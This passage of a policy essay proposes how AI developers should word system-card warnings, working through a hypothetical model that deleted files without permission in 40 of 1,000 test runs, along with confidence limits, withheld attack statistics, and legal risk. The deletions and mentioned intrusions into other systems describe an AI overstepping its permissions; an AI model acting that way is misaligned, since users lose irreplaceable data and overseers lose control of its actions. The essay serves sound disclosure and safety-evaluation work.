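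McCaslin and colleagues let a developer omit sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then provides a statement for the card. They also give an invented example of an informative omission, in which a test question about modifying a dangerous microbe has its key parts blacked out and a note gives the approximate length of the missing text. Readers learn how hard the question was without learning the answer. Under the proposed addition, a developer should still report whether the behavior happened, because that fact is usually much less dangerous than the method.

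### The file-deletion warning in four versions

The original warning was that the model "may take actions the user did not authorize". What should replace it depends on what the developer knows. Suppose again that 39 of the 40 deletions removed a temporary file and one removed an archive. If the released version was responsible, the card could read:

> The released version deleted files without permission in 40 of 1,000 test runs. Each run used an ordinary office request and a copy of a company's files. In 39 of the 40, it deleted one temporary file, and in the other it deleted an archive. The rate in customers' own work may be higher or lower, and customers may lose files they cannot replace.

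Both uses of "may" are about things the developer doesn't know. The breakdown prevents readers from picturing 40 lost archives.

If only an earlier checkpoint deleted files:

> An early version deleted files without permission in 40 of 1,000 runs on ordinary office requests. We changed its training. The released version deleted none in 5,000 runs of the same test, so its rate in that test is probably below 0.06%. It may still delete files in situations we did not test.

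If the developer looked for deletions and found none:

> We ran the released version 1,000 times on ordinary office requests and compared the files before and after each run. It deleted no files without permission, so the rate for requests like these is probably below 0.3%. It may still delete files in situations we did not test.

The method of checking matters because comparing the files would catch practically every deletion, whereas an automated search of the model's transcripts might miss some. If the developer had checked only 200 of the runs, it would have to give that number and raise the limit to about 1.5%.

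If the developer did not test for deletions:

> We have not tested whether the model deletes files without permission. It may do so, because it can use tools that delete files and our previous model did so in 12 of 1,000 test runs.

This version gives a reason for the warning, following the FDA's approach to expected reactions. Citing an older model can mislead readers into thinking the new one is different, as citing the 2019 write-down did in Funko's case, but the opening sentence prevents this.

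The hospital could now make a different decision with each of the four versions. With the first, it would probably let the model read and sort records but not delete them. At 50 tasks a day, the limits in the next two allow for up to one deletion a month and one a week, respectively, if the hospital's tasks resembled those in the test. It might accept the monthly risk for files that it backs up. With the last version, it would know to run its own test. If it gave the model 300 tasks on a copy of the archive and lost nothing, it could be fairly confident that the deletion rate on its own files was below 1%.

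### Longer cards

The four versions are 35 to 61 words long, while a sentence containing the original warning has ten. In a summary with 20 such warnings, the rules would add nearly 800 words, or about a page and a half. This is not much in a 300-page card, but the summary is the part people read.

System cards do not necessarily get longer over time. Khuu and colleagues report that OpenAI's cards grew from one page for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 60 for GPT-5 in 2025, but the card for GPT-5.1 was only 5 pages and the one for GPT-5.2 was 27. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their standard and found that many of its criteria needed only a few sentences.

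The objection is stronger if the rules apply to everything a model has done wrong. The FDA warns that exhaustive lists of adverse events obscure the important ones. It suggests listing first, for example, reactions that affect at least 10% of patients and occur at least twice as often as with a placebo. One or two reports are generally enough to put a serious reaction on the label if, like liver failure, it is unusual without the drug.

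This is a good reason to narrow the rules. A developer should put a severe behavior in the summary even if it happened once, but a minor one only if it is frequent or has become more frequent. The card can still use "may" for behaviors that practically every reader expects, such as factual errors, for much the same reason that Gap could warn about markdowns without listing them. The rates of these behaviors can go in the body of the card, where specialists will look for them. Reuel and colleagues designed their tool with separate views for researchers and other readers, and a card could likewise have a short version and a full one.

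### Details that could help an attacker

Amironesei and Dunietz note that evaluation results that help people decide whether a model suits them can also help malicious users. Knowing that a model deleted files in 40 runs would not help anyone do much harm, but a card that described a working method for getting the model to help with a biological weapon could.

Usually only the method is dangerous to publish, but sometimes the count is too. If a developer reports that one type of attack succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts and has not yet fixed the weakness, it has told attackers which attack to focus on. The rule on counts should therefore not apply when publishing the number would make an attack more likely. The developer would instead write that the attack sometimes succeeded, that it is withholding the rate until it has a fix, and that an independent party has seen the results.

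A developer could abuse this exception by claiming that an embarrassing number is dangerous to publish. The independent party's statement should therefore confirm both that the number exists and that there was a security reason to withhold it. The exception should end when the developer fixes the weakness.

### Numbers that look too exact

A figure of 4% describes the results of one test, but readers can mistake it for a fact about the model. A hospital might plan for exactly two deletions a day and be surprised by ten. Drug labels have the same problem, and the FDA asks companies to introduce trial results with a standard caution that rates from one drug's trials can't be directly compared with rates from another's and may not match the rates in practice. System cards need the same caution, particularly when readers compare developers. Reuel and colleagues looked at groups of results that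 more than one organization had reported and found differences above their 5% threshold in about half of the groups.

This objection affects how to write the number but is no reason to leave it out. "40 of 1,000 runs" is better than "4.0%" because it shows that the figure comes from a test of limited size. The FDA recommends rounding most percentages to whole numbers, except for serious reactions at low rates, where a fraction of a percent can matter. Leaving the number out wouldn't prevent false precision, because the hospital would still have to guess a rate. Experiments on drug leaflets show how far off such guesses can be.

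### Lawsuits that quote the card

A developer's lawyers may object that a plain admission will end up in a complaint. The concern has some basis, since four nonprofits have already quoted AI companies' warnings against them, but the risk depends on who is suing. A customer who read that the model deleted files in 40 of 1,000 runs and still gave it full access would have trouble claiming that the developer misled them. Tesla's acknowledgment of past difficulties similarly helped it against its investors. Disclosing the count offers less protection against people who never read the card, such as a patient whose records the hospital lost.

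Lawmakers could reduce the risk by limiting how plaintiffs use a developer's published test results. US courts already have a similar rule for repairs. If a company fixes a hazard after an accident, an injured person generally can't use the repair to prove that the company was negligent, partly because allowing this could discourage repairs. Extending the rule to system cards would have a drawback, because the patient might need the count to show that the developer knew of the danger. A narrower protection, covering only claims that the admission itself was the wrongdoing, would harm victims less but also reassure developers less.

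None of this narrows the wording rules, since a developer's logs can still be used in a lawsuit even if its system card says "may." The strongest answer to the objection would be a law requiring every developer to report in the same way, like the one Congress passed for cigarette companies, so that a frank company would no longer stand out.

### Developers who test more

Suppose one developer runs its model 100 times and reports no intrusions into other systems, while a competitor runs its own model 100,000 times and reports three. A rule that required only a count of observed events would make the more careful developer look worse, and companies would soon learn to test less.

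The rules should also require each developer to print the highest rate of the behavior that its test doesn't rule out, whether or not the test found any cases. For a developer that saw no cases in 100 runs, that limit is about 3% at 95% confidence. For a competitor that saw three cases in 100,000 runs, it is about 0.008%, nearly 400 times lower. A buyer who compared the limits would prefer the competitor's model, at least if the tests were equally demanding.

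Rates of bad behavior in different developers' system cards often won't be comparable. A developer that invents harder test situations will see more bad behavior than one that sticks to easy ones, and no calculation based on the number of runs can correct for this. The FDA recognizes a related problem in drug trials, where small, closely monitored studies can produce different rates from large ones, and it allows separate tables for them when the difference matters. Separate tables would help readers understand one developer's card but not compare it with another's.

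Comparing results across developers would require them to run the same test, preferably one that an outside body had designed and kept private so that nobody could train a model to pass it. There is little sign of this yet. Reuel and colleagues found that, for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection, only one party had reported results. The international network of testing bodies has so far left propensities such as deleting files or entering other people's systems for possible future publications.
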